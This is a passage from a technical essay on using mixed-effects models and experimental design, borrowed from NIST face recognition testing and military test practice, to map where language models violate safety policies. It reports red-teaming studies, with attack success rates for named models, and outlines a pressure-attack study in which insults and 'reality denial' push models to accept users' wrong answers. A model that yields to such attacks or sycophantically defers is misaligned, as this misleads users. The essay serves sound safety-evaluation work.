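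Phillips and colleagues point out that an explanation based on lighting is more useful to an operator, who can move a lamp but has no obvious way to control edge density. A limit based on edge density could also fail in a new setting. Glasses and hair across the forehead raise edge density too, so a rule learned from harsh sunlight might reject well-lit people with glasses. Nobody assigned the lighting at random, so its apparent effect may also be partly due to other factors. Knowing whether a photograph was taken outdoors still improved the predictions slightly after the model accounted for lighting.

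### Different algorithms, different effects

Combining three algorithms into one hid any differences between them. In *Factors that Influence Algorithm Performance*, Phillips, Beveridge and colleagues (2009) analyzed three algorithms separately, using 134,760 outcomes from an earlier NIST project, the Face Recognition Grand Challenge. Covariates had strong effects, but almost none affected all three algorithms in the same way and to the same degree. Verification rates varied more with the covariates than between the two best algorithms on average. A buyer who chose by average performance could therefore get the worse algorithm for their own conditions.

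The group got a similar result when it returned to the 2006 Vendor Test data with three algorithms. *FRVT 2006* (2010) describes cases in which edge density moved the estimated probability of verification from about 0.15 to 0.85, but the effect varied across algorithms and settings. A map of conditions made for one algorithm is therefore poor evidence about another, and a new version of the same algorithm may need a new map.

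These studies examined how often an algorithm recognizes the right person, while a later paper, *It's About the Face Impostor Distribution* (Phillips, Yates and colleagues, 2015), examined how often algorithms accept the wrong one. The researchers used 1,401 handheld videos of 265 people, filmed in places such as an office, a sunny lawn and a dark hallway. They set one threshold for each of three algorithms to give an overall false accept rate of 0.10, then calculated the rate for each of 22 pairings of environments. The rate ranged from 0.01 to 0.43 for one algorithm and from 0.04 to 0.24 for the one that varied least.

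Pairings with a higher verification rate also tended to have a higher false accept rate. In environments that looked easy because the algorithm recognized more people, it often accepted more pairs overall, whether or not they showed the same person. Someone who measured only verification would have recommended those environments. In tests of language models, matched harmless requests guard against the same mistake.

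### How NIST reports differences today

NIST now has enough photographs to directly measure error rates in many groups. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) ran 189 algorithms on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The rate of false positives, in which an algorithm matches two different people, often varied between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. The rate of false negatives, in which it fails to match two images of the same person, usually varied by a factor of less than 3.

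Grother and colleagues criticize studies that choose a different threshold for each group so that all groups have the same false positive rate. Most real systems use one threshold for everybody, so changing it for each group hides differences that users would experience. They recommend reporting false positive and false negative rates for every group at the threshold the system uses.

Conditions can still interact when their effects are measured directly. False negative rates were highest for Asian and American Indian people in police mugshots, but in lower-quality border photographs they were generally higher for people born in Africa and the Caribbean. The group with the highest false negative rate therefore depended on how the photographs were taken. Many algorithms had high false positive rates for East Asian faces, but a number of those developed in China had low ones.

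NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, part of the successor to the Vendor Test, summarizes these differences for each algorithm. Its false-positive table sets the threshold so that the overall rate is 0.00003, about 1 in 33,000, and compares groups defined by five regions, five age bands and two sexes. It lists the lowest and highest group rates, the ratio between them and several measures of spread. The ratio shows how unequal the errors are, but the highest rate determines whether an algorithm stays within a fixed limit for every group. An algorithm with group rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 500 has a ratio of only 2, yet it makes more errors in both groups than one with rates of 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, which has a ratio of 100.

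NIST also separates results by type of photograph. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that one new algorithm had the fourth-lowest rate of missed matches for mugshots and the fifth-lowest for border photographs. These results show where an algorithm does badly, but unlike a GLMM they don't estimate how much of a difference comes from lighting, pose or the people themselves. NIST still uses mixed-effects models for other questions. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, shows one for the aging of irises, in which each eye has its own starting point and rate of change.

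Grother also describes a "capture envelope" within which face recognition should work. It covers lighting, expression, resolution, blur and other image properties, and limits the head to 8 degrees of sideways tilt and 5 degrees of turning or nodding. Algorithms can still work far outside it. In one demonstration, they picked Grother out of 12 million people from a photograph with the head turned 90 degrees. But turning the head raises the rates of both false matches and missed ones, and algorithms can give very small images of two different people a high similarity score. A system used outside its envelope may therefore accept impostors as well as reject legitimate users.

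NIST's tests leave out some conditions that matter in practice. A study of airport face recognition, for example, did not focus on cameras, which Grother called "an influential variable" (NIST, 2021). The study suggested further tests that airlines and immigration authorities could run with their own equipment in their own airports.

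## Fitting mixed-effects models to language model safety data

The face recognition model can be applied to language models with few changes. Prompts take the place of people, because some prompts are more likely than others to lead to a violation in any setting, just as some people's faces are harder to match. Deployment settings such as language, tools and context length take the place of lighting and distance. The outcome is 1 if a response violates the safety policy and 0 if it doesn't.

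Testers can also send the same prompt many times and get different responses. These samples are nested in prompts, meaning that each sample belongs to one prompt, and samples from the same prompt tend to resemble one another. Many studies also give every prompt to several models, and some models are safer than others on every prompt.

For a study of two languages, with and without tools, the equation is

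log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *μ* + *α* · *L* + *β* · *T* + *γ* · *L* · *T* + *u*ᵢ + *v*ₘ

Here *p* is the probability that model *m* violates the policy on prompt *i*. *L* is 1 for the second language and 0 for English, and *T* is 1 with tools and 0 without. The fixed effects are *α* for the language, *β* for tools and *γ* for their interaction. The random effects *u*ᵢ and *v*ₘ are how far prompt *i* and model *m* deviate from typical ones, and *μ* is the log-odds of a violation for a typical prompt and model in English without tools. All samples from one prompt share the same *u*ᵢ, which accounts for their similarity. In a map for a single model, *v*ₘ drops out and *μ* describes that model alone.

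### A worked example

Suppose the violation rate for a typical prompt is 1% in English without tools, which is −4.6 in log-odds. The second language adds 1.0 to the log-odds, and tools add 1.2.

| Condition | Log-odds | Typical prompt | Average over prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, no tools | −4.6 | 1.0% | 4.1% |
| Second language, no tools | −3.6 | 2.7% | 8.4% |
| English, tools | −3.4 | 3.2% | 9.6% |
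| Second language and tools, no interaction | −2.4 | 8.4% | 17.7% |
| Second language and tools, interaction of 0.8 | −1.6 | 16.9% | 26.8% |

The two changes raise the typical prompt's rate by 1.7 and 2.2 percentage points on their own, and by 7.4 points together, even without an interaction. When rates are low, adding to the log-odds roughly multiplies the rate, so the two effects multiply. An interaction of 0.8 doubles the combined rate from 8.4% to 16.9%, so a tester who measured each change alone and assumed no interaction would predict 8.4%, half the true rate.

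### The typical prompt and the average over prompts

The last column of the table uses an assumed standard deviation of 1.92 in log-odds across prompts, taken from a red-teaming study discussed below. In English without tools, the typical prompt produces a violation 1% of the time. A prompt one standard deviation worse produces one 6.4% of the time, and a prompt two standard deviations worse, 32%. Safer prompts can't offset these higher rates, because their own rates can be at most one percentage point below the typical 1%. The average over all prompts is therefore 4.1%, and the worst sixth of prompts produce about 70% of the violations.

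An envelope should be based on the average rate, because *p*(*x*) describes requests drawn from a pool. This condition would appear to meet a 2% limit if an analyst used the typical rate from a regression table, but the model's average violation rate is about twice that limit. To get the average, an analyst can simulate many values of *u*, convert each one to a probability and average the probabilities. Averaging the log-odds before converting would return the typical rate instead.

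The same gap appears in real data. For *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*, Van Doren and Ford (2025) had 26 red teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) write 363 attacks that combined text and images, and a text-only version of each. They sent all 726 prompts to four models, and 17 annotators rated how harmful the responses were. Their GLMM has random effects for prompts and annotators. The prompt variance was 3.67, which gives the standard deviation of 1.92 used earlier, and the annotator variance was 0.43, so harm ratings varied much more across prompts than across annotators.

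| Model | Observed attack success rate | Estimate for a typical prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 11% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4o | 19% | 6.7% |
| Qwen VL Plus | 39% | 30.9% |
| Pixtral 12B | 62% | 71.5% |

For the three models with rates below 50%, the typical estimate is lower than the observed rate. For Pixtral, whose rate is above 50%, it is higher, because the resistant prompts lower the average more than the vulnerable ones raise it. The two columns are consistent with each other. For example, GPT-4o's typical estimates are 2.1% for prompts with images and 19.1% for text alone. Averaging these over the estimated spread of prompts and annotators gives about 8% and 29%, close to the observed rates of 8% and 30%.

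Comparing a typical-prompt estimate with an observed rate can be misleading. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) extended the earlier study to eight model releases and 82,256 ratings. The prompt variance was 2.32 and the annotator variance 0.36, although the fitting algorithm had not fully converged. The main text puts Claude Sonnet 3.5's attack success rate below 3%, which matches the typical-prompt estimate from the earlier study, but the appendix lists an observed rate of 9%. The newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 has an observed rate of 19%. Comparing 19% with 3% makes the increase look more than sixfold, but the observed rate roughly doubled.

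Even the doubling is uncertain, because 17 people rated the older models and a panel of 12 rated the newer ones. In the fitted model, the standard errors are about 0.24 for the newer models' effects and 0.06 or 0.07 for the older ones, probably because comparing the generations also means comparing the panels.

The choice of annotators may have changed whether GPT-5 looks safer than GPT-4o. *Same Model, Different Weakness* (Ford, Van Doren and colleagues, 2026) used ratings from nine of 12 English-speaking annotators and found an attack success rate of 18% for GPT-5 in English. *Alignment Drift* gives 27% on the same prompts. If both studies used the same responses, the other three annotators must have marked about half of GPT-5's responses as harmful. GPT-4o's rate was 19%, so GPT-5 looks slightly safer by the first figure and considerably less safe by the second.

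All these prompts were attacks. Ordinary requests may differ from one another more or less than attacks do, so a tester should estimate the prompt variance for the pool being tested instead of reusing 1.92.

### When the effect of a condition varies

So far, the second language has added the same amount to the log-odds for every prompt and model. The random effects *u*ᵢ and *v*ₘ are random intercepts, which means that they raise or lower the log-odds equally in every condition. A random slope lets the effect of a condition vary too. To include random slopes for language, the analyst replaces *α* · *L* with

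(*α* + *a*ᵢ + *b*ₘ) · *L*

where *a*ᵢ is the extra effect of the language on prompt *i* and *b*ₘ is its extra effect on model *m*.

Suppose the effect still averages 1.0 but varies between models with a standard deviation of 0.8. For a typical prompt with a 1% violation rate in English, the rate in the second language would range from about 0.6% to 12% across the middle 95% of models. The average effect alone would predict 2.7% for all of them.

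An average can also hide effects in opposite directions. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) pools refusals from four models in six languages, but it also reports the language effects separately for each model because the pooled effects average opposite effects in different models. *DEPART* (2026), a study of performance gaps between languages, gives each model its own slope for how many pieces the model's tokenizer splits words into. The pooled effect was close to zero because the slopes had different signs.

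*DEPART* covers seven models, about 18 benchmarks and 54 languages. A separate fixed effect for every pairing would require hundreds of estimates from sparse data, so *DEPART* uses random effects for the pairings, which pull the estimates for poorly measured pairings toward zero.

Leaving out random slopes can make an analyst too confident. In *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), which analyzed automated scoring of school answers, models with only random intercepts gave overly optimistic or unstable conclusions about the fixed effects because they treated real differences between items as noise. But data often can't support random slopes. *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?* (2026), a study of translation, tried adding slopes for each language model and got singular fits, in which the software estimates some variance as zero or some correlation as perfect. The study reported the simpler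 model and published the details of the failed fits.

*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends adding random slopes when a condition varies within prompts, unless fitting problems force a simplification. Most safety tests vary the condition within prompts, because testers translate the same request or repeat it with tools. If the slopes can't be estimated, a tester can compare the conditions separately for each language model, which would at least show whether a condition has opposite effects on different models.

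### Which prompts the result should cover

An average violation rate can refer to the prompts in the test or to all prompts like them. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) makes the same distinction between benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions in a test, and generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Deployers need the generalized violation rate, because their users won't send the test prompts.

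Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider than those for accuracy on the fixed test set because they include the variation from sampling the questions. As a result, two models may differ significantly on the fixed set but not over the wider population. A safety tester who treats 300 prompts as the whole population will report too narrow an interval for deployment, no matter how many times they run each prompt.

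Keller and colleagues tested 22 language models on three benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. The usual method, which computes a standard error from the spread of scores across questions, gave unnecessarily wide intervals for benchmark accuracy. Its intervals for generalized accuracy were valid, but a GLMM produced narrower ones and required more assumptions about the data. None of the benchmarks measures safety, and policy violations are usually much rarer than wrong answers, so the gain in precision may not carry over to safety data.

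A GLMM can also separate variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, describes a set of models that averaged about 83% on two kinds of reasoning task. The models answered each word problem about tables fairly consistently but found some much harder than others. The logical fallacy questions were more alike in difficulty, but the models answered each one less consistently.

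A violation rate of 5% could mean that 5% of prompts always lead to a violation, or that every prompt does so 5% of the time. In the first case, repeating a prompt doesn't change the outcome, and filtering out the bad prompts might solve the problem. In the second, someone who sends any one prompt 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one violation.

### Sharing information between conditions

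Most maps include conditions with few trials. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a method and software package from the UK AI Security Institute for analyzing such data. The package fits hierarchical Bayesian models, which are mixed-effects models that combine the data with a prior, a distribution describing which values seemed plausible before the test. With partial pooling, as in the Institute's model of graders, estimates for groups with little data also use data from related groups, which moves them toward the common average.

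In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions correctly. The average over all the questions is about 78%, because there are more than five times as many reasoning questions. The hierarchical estimate of overall performance falls midway between the two groups. Neither figure weights the two kinds of task by how often they occur in a particular deployment.

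Luettgau and colleagues also analyzed GAIA, a benchmark in which models use tools to complete 165 tasks. On most tasks, models succeeded either in every attempt or in none. Safety prompts could show a similar pattern, with models always refusing some and always complying with others. To fit the GAIA data, the researchers used a beta-binomial model, which draws a separate success rate for each combination of language model, task and reasoning effort. Its estimated accuracy in predicting new data was better than that of an ordinary binomial model.

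*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, a 2026 follow-up, compares hierarchical models with simple confidence intervals and two bootstrap methods, which resample the data to see how much the results change. Methods that ignored the structure of the data gave biased estimates. On the benchmark with tools, the hierarchical model's estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those of the cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole groups. That stability is useful, but it comes partly from pulling estimates together, so a stable estimate can still be wrong.

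Partial pooling is risky when one condition really is worse than the others. Suppose similar conditions have a typical violation rate of 1%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in log-odds, and a new condition produces 2 violations in 20 independent trials. By a standard approximation, the pooled estimate for the new condition is 2.1%, against an observed rate of 10%. With 20 violations in 200 trials, the pooled estimate would be 6.7%. The 2.1% estimate is sensibly cautious about a small sample if the new condition belongs to the same family as the others, but it hides most of the problem if the condition differs in some important way. Testers can reduce this risk by giving a suspicious condition its own fixed effect and reporting its raw count beside the pooled estimate.

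### Conditions with no violations

Some conditions in safety data have no violations, which makes ordinary logistic regression fail. A rate of zero corresponds to log-odds of minus infinity, so the fit keeps improving as the estimated effect of that condition becomes more negative. Statisticians call this separation. Software may stop at a large negative estimate and report it with a very large standard error. *Overlapped We Stand, Separated We Fall* (2026) warns that analysts who don't know about separation may take such output at face value.

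Separation is common when violations are rare. With a true violation rate of 1% and 100 independent trials, the chance of seeing no violations is 37%. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) simulated samples of 100 with similar event rates, and ordinary logistic regression was unstable in a large fraction of them.

One response is to drop the groups without events, as Bonás and colleagues did with three models in one of their regressions. But this removes the safest groups, so the result describes only the others. More trials can help if the true rate is above zero. Exact logistic regression, which avoids the usual large-sample approximations, works for small datasets.

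A popular alternative is Firth's correction, which adds a small penalty that keeps the estimates finite. In a simple comparison of two conditions, it is equivalent to adding half a violation and half a safe response to each. Suppose English has 3 violations in 300 trials and the second language has none in 300. The corrected rates are 1.16% and 0.17%, so the estimated effect of language is large but finite. *Please Reach Out* (2026) used this method to study when models refer distressed users to professional help, because some models made no referrals for the mildest prompts. It also used profile intervals, which can be longer on one side of the estimate than the other, as they should be for a rate near zero.

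Firth's correction also pulls predicted probabilities toward 50%, which matters when comparing a rate with a limit. In the example, the corrected rates average 0.66%, but the observed rate over both languages was 0.5%. *Assessing covariate-adjusted risk differences in small-sample clinical trials* (2026) describes a remedy that shifts the intercept until the average prediction matches the observed rate, without changing the other effects. The estimate for the second language still isn't an upper bound. With no violations in 300 independent trials, the 95% upper bound is 1%, about six times the corrected rate for that language.

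Bayesian priors also keep estimates finite, but with little data they can largely determine the estimate. In one of their examples, Luettgau and colleagues give the overall log-odds a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This suits a benchmark on which scores between about 12% and 88% are plausible, but a violation rate of 1% is 4.6 standard deviations from the prior's mean. Applied directly to a condition with ten trials and no violations, this prior gives an estimated violation rate of about 17%. A prior of the same width centered on 1% gives about 1.3%. *Same Model, Different Weakness* uses a wider prior with a standard deviation of 2, and its 52,272 ratings outweigh the prior for most purposes. A tester with ten trials should report results under several priors, and should include a condition in the envelope only if it qualifies under more than one of them.

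### Too few models

Studies often include hundreds of prompts but only a handful of models. If a tester estimates the standard deviation between four models as 1.0, the 95% interval runs from about 0.6 to 3.7, even if the tester knows each model's effect exactly. With an interval that wide, predictions for a fifth model would be almost useless. When there are so few models, it usually makes more sense to treat each as a fixed effect and draw conclusions only about those models.

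Repeating the analysis with each language model left out in turn shows whether one model drives the result. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026), a study of the software around agents, does this for its main analysis. If removing one model reverses the effect of tools, the average effect is a poor guide to any model outside the study. The models in a study are also rarely a random sample, because testers choose popular ones. Several may come from the same developer, so 30 models may provide fewer than 30 independent pieces of evidence.

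### Checking the predictions

A mixed-effects model is useful for mapping an envelope mainly because it can predict results for untested combinations. The usual measures of fit are a weak test of those predictions because they estimate how well the fitted model would predict more data of the same kind. If an analyst removes random responses and predicts them from the rest, the remaining data still include other responses from the same condition, often to the same prompt.

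A harder check leaves out an entire condition. In the worked example, the analyst would fit the model without any data for the second language with tools, predict a typical rate of 8.4% for that condition, and compare the prediction with the observed results. If the true rate for typical prompts is 16.9%, about 17 of 100 independent trials on such prompts will contain violations. That is roughly three standard errors above the prediction, so even a test this small would probably reveal the missing interaction. The analyst can repeat the check for each combination and report the largest errors as well as the average, because one large underestimate could put a dangerous condition inside the envelope.

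Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) used a similar check for models in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*. They selected informative test prompts using 75% of their models and measured how well those prompts predicted full benchmark scores for the remaining 25%, repeating this over 20 random splits. This tests generalization to new models, but not to new conditions.

### How other methods compare

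The simplest alternative is ordinary logistic regression with cluster-robust standard errors. It estimates the fixed effects as if responses were independent, then adjusts the standard errors for correlation among responses to the same prompt. It makes no assumption about how prompt effects are distributed. Gringras, for example, planned a mixed model for the scaffold study but replaced it.

*RefusalBench* (2026), a test of refusals on biology research prompts, prefers this method because differences between prompts explained only 2.2% of the variance in outcomes. That share depends on the scale, and on the log-odds scale the reported prompt variance of 0.405 is about 11% of the total by the usual formula. With 100 responses per prompt, even a correlation of 0.022 between responses to the same prompt would multiply the variance of an average by 3.2, so *RefusalBench* still needed to account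 for clustering by prompt.

In other prompt sets, responses to the same prompt are much more similar. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* used a related method and estimated a within-prompt correlation of 0.45 for harmful prompts. With about 120 responses per prompt, this correlation would multiply the variance of an overall refusal rate by more than 50. Comparisons between languages are much less affected, because the same prompts appear in each language.

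The two methods also estimate different effects. In the worked example, the second language adds 1.0 to the log-odds for any given prompt. Over all prompts, it raises the average rate from 4.1% to 8.4%, an increase of only about 0.8 in log-odds. The mixed model estimates the 1.0, and cluster-robust regression estimates the 0.8. The latter's predictions therefore need no conversion to give the average rate, which an envelope requires. But cluster-robust regression can't borrow information for conditions with few trials, identify the problem prompts or fix separation. It also needs a reasonable number of clusters, so it doesn't solve the problem of having only four models.

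Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it separates the ability of students from the difficulty of questions. In the version that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues use, the log-odds of a safe response are

*a* · (*θ* − *b*)

where *θ* is the model's ability to respond safely, *b* is the prompt's difficulty and *a* is its discrimination, which measures how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. If *a* is 1 for every prompt, this is the mixed-effects equation with only model and prompt effects. To describe deployment, researchers have to add conditions, as *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) does for language.

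Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted this equation to eight benchmarks and up to 192 models. Discrimination varied about tenfold between prompts within each benchmark, so a GLMM that treats all prompts as equally informative misses real differences between them. But the extra parameters are hard to estimate. When they fitted the equation separately to two halves of the models, the 25 most discriminating AdvBench prompts in one half kept only 28% of their discrimination in the other. Adding priors raised this to 68%.

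The researchers also found that no single safety ability could summarize the results. One factor explained 47% of the variance between models, and three explained 77%. Models that did well on two benchmarks of harmful requests tended to do badly on a benchmark of over-refusal, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. About ten well-chosen prompts were enough to estimate a model's score on several of the benchmarks. But the researchers chose those prompts to distinguish between models, so the prompts may not be the best ones for detecting how one model's behavior changes when it is given tools or used in a new language.

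Generalizability theory, also from educational testing, estimates how much a score would change if the tester had used other equally acceptable prompts, judges or runs. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) explains its two stages. A G-study estimates how much variance comes from each source, and a D-study uses those estimates to predict the precision of a future test. The G-study can use the same random effects as a mixed model, as in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026). That paper applies the theory to automated evaluations and lets testers weigh more prompts against more repetitions within a fixed budget.

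The worked example shows how much this trade matters. In English without tools, with an average violation rate of 4.1%, a budget of 1,000 responses gives these standard errors:

| Design | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 1,000 prompts, 1 response each | 0.6 points |
| 100 prompts, 10 responses each | 1.0 points |
| 10 prompts, 100 responses each | 2.8 points |

With 100 prompts, even unlimited repetition would leave a standard error of about 0.9 points.

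## Choosing which conditions to test

Even a short list of deployment settings produces more conditions than most testers can cover. Combining ten languages, four context lengths, three tool settings, five personas and six domains gives 3,600 conditions.

By the earlier formula for the upper bound, showing with 95% confidence that the violation rate in one condition is below 1% takes 299 independent trials without a violation. The number comes from solving 0.99ⁿ = 0.05:

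*n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

When the limit *p* is low, the number of trials needed is roughly 3/*p*, because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives 300 trials for a limit of 1% and 3,000 for a limit of 0.1%.

Running 299 trials in each of the 3,600 conditions takes 1,076,400 trials, and in practice the tester would need more. A condition with a true violation rate of only 0.1% still has a 26% chance of producing a violation in 299 trials, and allowing for one violation raises the requirement to 473 trials. Unsafe conditions can also pass by chance: if every condition had a true violation rate of 1%, about 180 of the 3,600 would show no violations in 299 trials. To be 95% confident that none of them passes, the tester would have to require 1,113 clean trials in each condition, or about four million in total.

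Those trials also need many different prompts. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) shows that rewording a harmful query can change the probability of a harmful response by orders of magnitude.

### Varying several settings at once

The simplest way to test fewer conditions is to change one setting at a time. The tester starts from a baseline, such as English with a short context, no tools, a default persona and general questions, and tries each alternative separately. This takes only 24 conditions, but none of them combines two changes, so the tester can't detect interactions like the one that doubled the violation rate in the earlier example.

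Changing one setting at a time is also inefficient, as Telford (2007) explains in *A Brief Introduction to Design of Experiments*. Factorial experiments, which Ronald Fisher developed in the 1920s and 1930s, vary all the settings together, so every trial provides information about every setting.

A factorial experiment can need far fewer trials than changing one covariate at a time. Detecting a rise in the violation rate from 1% to 2% with 80% probability takes about 2,300 independent trials at each of a covariate's two settings. With five such covariates, changing one at a time would take 2,300 trials at the baseline and 2,300 for each change, or 13,800 in total. A factorial experiment needs about 4,600 if average violation rates are similar, because half of its trials fall at each setting of every covariate.

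A full factorial experiment tests every combination of settings, so five covariates with two settings each require 32 conditions. A fractional factorial tests a carefully chosen subset, but this causes aliasing, which means the data can't distinguish one effect from another. The table shows four of the eight combinations of two languages, tools on or off, and two personas. The log-odds come from the earlier worked example, and the persona has no effect.

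| Language | Tools | Persona | Log-odds of a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Off | Expert | −4.6 |
| Second language | Off | Default | −3.6 |
| English | On | Default | −3.4 |
| Second language | On | Expert | −1.6 |

The interaction between language and tools makes the expert persona appear to add 0.4 to the log-odds, with an average of −3.1 compared with −3.5 for the default persona. More trials in the same four conditions would only make this false effect look more certain.

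A fractional experiment's resolution describes which effects it can separate. At resolution III, the average effect of a covariate may be indistinguishable from an interaction between two others, as in the table. Resolution IV prevents this, but some two-way interactions may still be indistinguishable from one another. Resolution V separates all average effects and two-way interactions, provided interactions among three or more covariates are negligible. Testing five covariates with two settings each requires 8 conditions at resolution III and 16 at resolution V.

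Resolution V designs need more runs than resolution IV designs, and the difference grows with the number of covariates. Telford describes a missile-defense study with 47 covariates, which would need at least 128 runs at resolution IV and 4,096 at resolution V. Telford suggests screening at resolution IV first, then running a resolution V experiment on the covariates that mattered.

Using only two settings per covariate leaves the others untested. A test of English and Hindi provides no direct evidence about the other eight languages, and a test of the shortest and longest contexts could miss a peak in between. Optimal designs can handle more settings and exclude impossible combinations. The tester specifies a statistical model, and software chooses the conditions that will estimate it most precisely. With all the settings in the opening example, a model with every two-way interaction has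 221 coefficients, so it needs at least 221 conditions.

"Most precisely" has several definitions. D-optimal designs reduce the overall uncertainty in the coefficients, I-optimal designs reduce the average uncertainty in the predictions, and G-optimal designs reduce the largest uncertainty in any prediction. The G criterion seems best suited to an operating envelope, where one badly predicted condition can matter more than the average. But every optimal design depends on the statistical model the tester specifies, and a design built for two-way interactions may be unable to reveal a three-way interaction. For yes/no outcomes, the best design also depends on the violation rates, which the tester has to guess or estimate in a pilot study.

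### Covering every pair of settings

A pairwise covering array is a set of conditions in which every pair of settings appears at least once, so each language appears with each domain, each persona with each tool setting, and so on. Ten languages and six domains make 60 pairs, and each condition contains only one of them, so the array needs at least 60 conditions. Covering every combination of three settings would take at least 300 conditions.

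The idea of testing pairs of settings comes from software testing. *Combinatorial Testing for Cybersecurity and Reliability* (Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues, 2016) summarizes NIST research showing that one or two parameters cause most software failures, and that progressively fewer failures involve three or more. A pairwise array will find any bug that appears whenever two particular settings occur together.

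A language model might fail only once in 50 trials in a bad condition, so a single trial would miss the problem 98% of the time. When a violation occurs, the covering array may not show which of the condition's ten pairs of settings caused it. *TestifAI* (2026), a paper on testing deep learning systems, points out that covering arrays are designed for diversity and coverage and do not predict how interactions affect behavior.

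The guarantee also depends on how the tester defines the covariates, as *M³-Test* (2026) explains for models that answer questions about images. If the tester treats persona as one covariate, a pairwise array includes every persona in every language. If the tester splits persona into role and tone, the array includes every role and every tone in each language but may omit a combination of all three, such as a curt medical expert in Hindi.

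At 299 trials per condition, the designs cost very different amounts:

| Design | Conditions | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Every combination | 3,600 | 1,076,400 |
| Optimal design with all two-way interactions | at least 221 | at least 66,079 |
| Pairwise covering array | at least 60 | at least 17,940 |
| One change at a time | 24 | 7,176 |
| Two settings per covariate, resolution V | 16 | 4,784 |

Testers can also run a few trials in every condition and combine the results with a mixed-effects model. Ten trials in each of the 3,600 conditions make 36,000 in total. No condition could qualify on its own results, because the upper bound after ten clean trials is 26%. But each pairing of a language with a domain covers 60 conditions, so it would have 600 trials. If all 600 are clean, the upper bound on the average rate across those conditions is 0.5%. The mixed-effects model uses the pooled results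 to estimate the rate in each condition.

Partial pooling can hide one bad condition among good neighboring ones. A condition with a true violation rate of 5% has a 60% chance of showing no violations in ten trials.

### The Pentagon's 2013 memorandum

Military testers also have to judge systems across many conditions with limited budgets. In July 2013 the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation sent the heads of the military's test organizations a memorandum on planning such tests, *Best Practices for Assessing the Statistical Adequacy of Experimental Designs*. It defines the goal of operational testing as characterizing "a system's performance across the operational envelope".

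The memorandum objects to the common practice of choosing a test's size by calculating power, the probability that the test detects an effect of a given size, for a single hypothesis about the system's average performance. That calculation accounts for the number of trials but not the conditions they cover, so it rates 10,000 trials in English without tools as highly as 10,000 spread over many languages and tool settings. The memorandum tells planners to calculate power for the effect of each factor, its term for a covariate, because this distinguishes good designs from flawed ones.

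It makes an exception when a system has to meet a fixed threshold and testers must be confident that it does. An operating envelope has such a threshold, the limit *t*. A safety tester therefore needs enough trials both to detect the effects of covariates and to bring the upper bounds below the limit.

DOT&E considers covering arrays useful for finding faults in software that always gives the same result for the same input. It calls them inappropriate in most cases for characterizing performance, because they have low power to detect differences between conditions. It also warns against testing only the most stressful cases, which may reveal problems but can't show which factor caused them or how the system performs elsewhere. If a test uses large targets only at long range and small ones only at short range, nobody can separate the effect of size from that of distance. Similarly, a safety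 tester who turned tools on in every long conversation and off in every short one couldn't separate the effect of tools from that of conversation length.

The memorandum adds that experimental design offers no "magical" way to predict performance in untested regions. Estimating a rate at 50,000 tokens from tests at 10,000 and 100,000 still requires a statistical model, but there are data on both sides of the estimate. Tests up to 100,000 tokens provide much weaker support for a claim about a million.

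O'Brien (2025), in *Advancing the Test Science of LLM-enabled Systems*, applies this approach to language models and notes that Pentagon instructions issued in 2024 reiterate the office's standards. The factors O'Brien lists include typing errors, jargon, users' experience and document format. Even a simple system that answers questions from a set of documents has too many factors to test fully, so evaluators have to set priorities. O'Brien also recommends keeping the system fixed during a test and repeating the test after updates.

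### Whether simple effects dominate

According to the memorandum, models with two-way interactions should be adequate for most systems, because a few average effects and low-order interactions usually dominate, a pattern engineers call the sparsity of effects. If this pattern doesn't hold for language models, designs that test few conditions could miss dangerous ones.

Studies of single prompts offer some support for designs that look for simple effects first. *ProxySPEX* (2025) hides parts of a prompt and measures how the output changes. When a combination of many parts has a strong influence, smaller combinations of the same parts usually do too. Deployment settings differ from parts of a prompt, however, so this pattern may not hold for them. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) finds that rewording a prompt can change the interactions inside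 a model even when its final output stays the same. A setting that leaves the output unchanged in one test may therefore still affect it in another.

*Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?* (An, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports a full factorial experiment on six models. The system prompt told the model to prioritize either truth or the user's satisfaction. The user's message could include any combination of commands, insults, conditional approval, and "reality denial", a demand to ignore outside facts and rules that contradicted the user. The experiment covered all 32 combinations of system prompt and these four kinds of pressure. One outcome was whether the model accepted a wrong answer that the user suggested, so the study measures deference, not compliance with harmful requests.

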